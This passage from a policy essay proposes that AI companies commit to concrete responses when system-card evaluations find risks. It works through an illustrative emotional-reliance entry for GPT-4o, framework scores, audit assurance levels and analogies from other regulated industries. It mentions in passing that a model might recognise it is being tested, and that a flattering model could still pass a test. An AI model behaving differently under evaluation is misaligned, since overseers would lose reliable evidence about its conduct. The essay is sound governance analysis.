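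The company should set the threshold for failing a test before it sees any results. Otherwise it can reinterpret the threshold afterwards, as Anthropic did with one of its biological thresholds. A dated public record of the test and its threshold would expose any reinterpretation. None of the twelve frameworks came close to setting numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

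The rule should state what action the company must take if the model fails a test. Companies often write that they "may consider" a measure, which commits them to nothing. A simple check is to give the rule and a failing score to two outsiders. If they disagree about what the company must do next, the rule is too vague.

Each action needs a deadline, set as a calendar date so that any delay is obvious. If the deadline were tied to the next major release, a company could avoid it by calling the next version a preview or by using the model only internally. Greenblatt, in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, also thinks there are better approaches than the established system card.

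The next system card should repeat the entry and give the result, even if the company considers the problem solved. A company could drop the entry or report only an average that hides a bad result for one group. Numbering the entries would make a missing one easy to spot.

Numbering risks doesn't help if a company never discloses them. Requiring a response to each disclosed risk gives companies another reason not to disclose, as lawsuits already do. *Unmitigated?* (2026) recommends that companies report on a standard set of risks and state which measures address each one. It found that 85% of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

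An independent checker should confirm the evaluation result and what the company did about it. A company could choose a friendly checker or give a strict one too little time. Publishing who paid the checker, what they saw and how long they worked would reveal this. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard record for such details, which most evaluation reports leave out.

A company could adopt all seven parts and later abandon them. An auditor can report a broken promise but usually can't stop a launch. Legislators can make the duty binding. They would do better to require the seven parts than to write a particular test score into law, because the tests change often.

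### The emotional reliance warning as an entry

The entry below turns OpenAI's August 2024 warning about emotional reliance on GPT-4o into a duty to respond. Apart from the warning's date, all the dates and numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Illustrative entry, 8 August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Risk | GPT-4o encourages users to depend on it or to prefer it to other people |
| Owner | The head of ChatGPT, who can delay the wider release of voice |
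| Measure | Share of 1,000 simulated conversations in which at least one reply breaks a written policy; clinicians check a sample |
| Baseline | The text version already in use, tested by 30 August; suppose that it fails in 8% of conversations |
| Threshold | More than 5% is a failure |
| Release condition | Voice stays in its limited trial until it passes |
| Product already in use | The text version must pass within 90 days, or OpenAI restores an earlier version that does |
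| Later updates | Any update that changes the model's behaviour must pass the same test |
| Review date | 8 February 2025, using a study of real users over at least 28 days |
| Publication | All results in the next card, or in a dated note by the review date if there is no new card |
| Outside check | An independent group runs its own private set of conversations |

The measure counts conversations rather than replies because one harmful exchange matters even if most replies are fine. Comparison with the baseline shows whether voice makes an existing problem worse. The user study tests whether the score is related to what happens in people's lives.

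The 5% threshold is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes problems that lack scientific consensus from those where companies fail to apply an agreed practice. There is no scientific consensus on how much attachment to a chatbot is harmful, so OpenAI would have to explain its threshold and revise it after the user study. It could still record the threshold before testing.

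OpenAI began the wider release of voice 47 days after the warning. It could probably have built a rough test by then, because it had data from its red-teaming, but consulting clinicians properly might have taken longer. The entry could have delayed voice by weeks or months. The clause on updates would also have required OpenAI to test the April 2025 version of GPT-4o for emotional reliance, though a model that flatters users can still pass that test.

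The number of conversations affects how often the test gives the wrong answer. The table assumes that the conversations are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes.

| True share of bad conversations | Result with 100 conversations | Result with 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, so the model should pass | Fails 21% of the time | Fails 5% of the time |
| 6%, so the model should fail | Passes 44% of the time | Passes 10% of the time |

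Even the larger test can be gamed by repeating it. If OpenAI ran it five times on the model with a true rate of 6%, the company would have a 41% chance of passing at least once. OpenAI should therefore publish every run, and should not be able to pass by repeating the test on an unchanged model.

### Outside scores of safety frameworks

Before any model fails a test, outsiders can check whether a company's framework contains the parts of a duty to respond. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI did this for twelve companies that published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

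The assessment used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each criterion is scored from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency.

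| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% each |
| NVIDIA, xAI | 16% each |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science. Governance had the most room for improvement, with a median score of 20% and a possible score of 75% if a company copied the best existing commitments.

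The scores measure written promises, so a careful company with a vague framework can score lower than a careless one with a detailed framework. The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, but two other assessments put Google DeepMind ahead. SaferAI also helped write the framework that came third, which belongs to the Emirati AI company G42. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

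The study assessed Anthropic's policy before its 2026 overhaul. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published fuller frameworks, but that these still have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

### Frontier AI auditing

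An audit can go further than a score by checking whether the company kept its promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims and assess their practices. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The paper's list of risks includes emotional dependence on AI, which most laws on advanced models leave out.

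They describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Obvious gaps in documents and safeguards | Differences between the documents and actual practice |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Selective reporting and broken policies in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere and sophisticated fraud |
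| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

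An ordinary evaluation can show that a model is risky, but not who knew about the risk or what they decided, so it isn't enough to check whether a developer met a response duty. An AAL-1 auditor could rerun the emotional reliance test on GPT-4o, for example, but would need the release records and staff interviews that come with AAL-2 to confirm that OpenAI had held back voice after a failure and had not hidden earlier runs.

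Audit findings also go out of date when a company updates its product. Under the proposal, each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse when they change. This would suit ChatGPT, because some of its important changes have come without a new system card.

An auditor's independence is harder to secure. If the company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor may soften a finding to keep the client. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings. They want researchers to find other ways to pay for audits, and they propose a body to oversee the auditors.

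Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that an AI insurance company has donated to AVERI. Insurers could give AI developers a financial reason to accept audits by requiring them for coverage. But insurers may care less about harms that rarely lead to claims.

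Current outside testing falls well short of the proposal. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal. Developers also funded some of the outside groups that evaluated them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time.

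In early December 2026, the White House announced that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would each hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, regardless of what the auditor later finds.

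### Critical reviews of system cards

Outsiders can review a system card without confidential access. A good review checks whether the tests and other evidence support the conclusions, and whether something else could explain the results, such as the model recognising that it is being tested. The reviewer can also ask the people who designed a test whether the company interpreted the results correctly.

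*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how open and verifiable the reporting was. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks reports on three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests.

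Reviews like these are cheaper and faster than audits, and several groups can examine the same card. Reviewers can find a missing threshold or a weak argument, but not a result that the company left out. They should also criticise companies that publish little, because otherwise companies that publish more will have a reason to write shorter cards.

### Doubts about evaluations

All these proposals assume that finding a risk helps to reduce it. Mukobi (2024) challenges this in *Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations*. He gives six ways evaluations may fail to improve understanding of a risk, for instance because the risk arises outside the AI system or because real-world use reveals more than evaluations do. He also gives four ways better understanding may fail to reduce the risk, including the difficulty of enforcing commitments. Evaluations also take money and researchers away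 from other safety work.

A duty to respond mainly addresses enforcement. It can't fix a bad test, and it may make one more harmful because the company would have to act on the results. This is why the emotional reliance entry includes a user study. SecureBio's finding about DNA orders led OpenAI to correct a model before release, which is evidence against the strongest version of Mukobi's argument. An evaluation can reduce a risk when the developer is willing to act.

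In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht worries about the "normalization of inaction". If companies repeatedly publish alarming results and launch anyway, readers may stop finding them alarming. A rule that attaches an action to each result would help only if the company follows it, and could be worse than having no rule if the company ignores it.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* raises a more basic objection. It argues that when experts disagree about whether a technology could cause human extinction, companies should have to prove it safe before they continue. Most evaluation regimes instead let a company proceed until someone finds a problem. The illustrative entry partly reverses this by keeping voice in a limited trial until it passes. This is workable for a chatbot's effect on its users, which researchers can study on a small scale, but much less reassuring for a catastrophe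 that nobody can safely test.

### Evidence from restaurants, water and drugs

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their inspection grades. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found similar falls in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak before the reform had also made the later figures look better. The benefit to health is therefore doubtful, even though the scores improved. A chatbot's safety score could likewise improve without the chatbot becoming safer.

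Drinking water regulation provides better evidence that disclosure can change conduct. A 1996 US law made water suppliers report breaches of safety standards to their customers. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the reports directly to customers, reduced their total violations by 30–44% and the more severe health violations by 40–57%.

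These water suppliers had to meet legal limits on contaminants and tell the people at risk when they failed. System cards usually come with neither requirement. The comparison is imperfect because laboratories can measure contaminants more reliably than anyone can measure emotional reliance. Water customers also usually have only one supplier, so they can complain but not switch. ChatGPT users can switch, though those most attached to it may be the least willing.

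Drug regulation shows that promised follow-up can run late once a product is on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug early, on promising but incomplete evidence, if the manufacturer agrees to confirm the benefit later. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials* (2022), the US health department's inspector general examined 278 such approvals. Confirmatory trials were still incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those 104 approvals had at least one trial past its original completion date.

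Even a completed trial may not lead to quick action. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. In 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants a drug early approval. An AI company could start its user study before a wide release.

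Drug trials can take years because they need enough patients with a particular disease. A developer can test a chatbot on simulated conversations in days, so long delays in those tests are harder to excuse, though this doesn't apply to studies of lasting dependence. The FDA also has the legal power to withdraw a drug, while nobody has comparable power over most promises in a system card.

### Costs, delay, gaming and false alarms

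A duty to respond to disclosed risks would cost the largest developers little compared with building their models. But an AAL-2 audit of every risk would be wasteful, and a small company might not be able to afford it. It makes sense to reserve deep audits for severe risks and for companies with many users, and to rely on public reviews for the rest.

Delay can also harm users when the new product is safer in other ways. For example, GPT-Live-1 did better than the older voice model on self-harm but slightly worse on emotional reliance. A rule that blocked release after any decline would have kept the older model in use, even though this decline may have been due to chance.

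An override can deal with such cases by letting senior leaders release a model that failed a test if they publish the score, their reasons, the extra safeguards and a date for another test. A company could abuse this, but frequent overrides would be easy to count. Commercial reasons should never justify an override when the risk is mass death.

Private test questions are harder to train for, but also harder for outsiders to criticise. One compromise is to publish the method and some examples while an independent group keeps the rest private. The group would need to replace questions regularly, since models and testing methods change. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

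The threshold for requiring a response should depend on whether a false alarm or a missed problem would do more harm. A false alarm about emotional reliance might delay a new voice for a few weeks, while a missed problem could affect many people before anyone notices, which supports a low threshold for new features. For a product already in use, a false alarm could lead the company to withdraw a companion that people depend on. The company should usually retest and add safeguards first, and withdraw the product only if the safeguards fail or the harm is severe.
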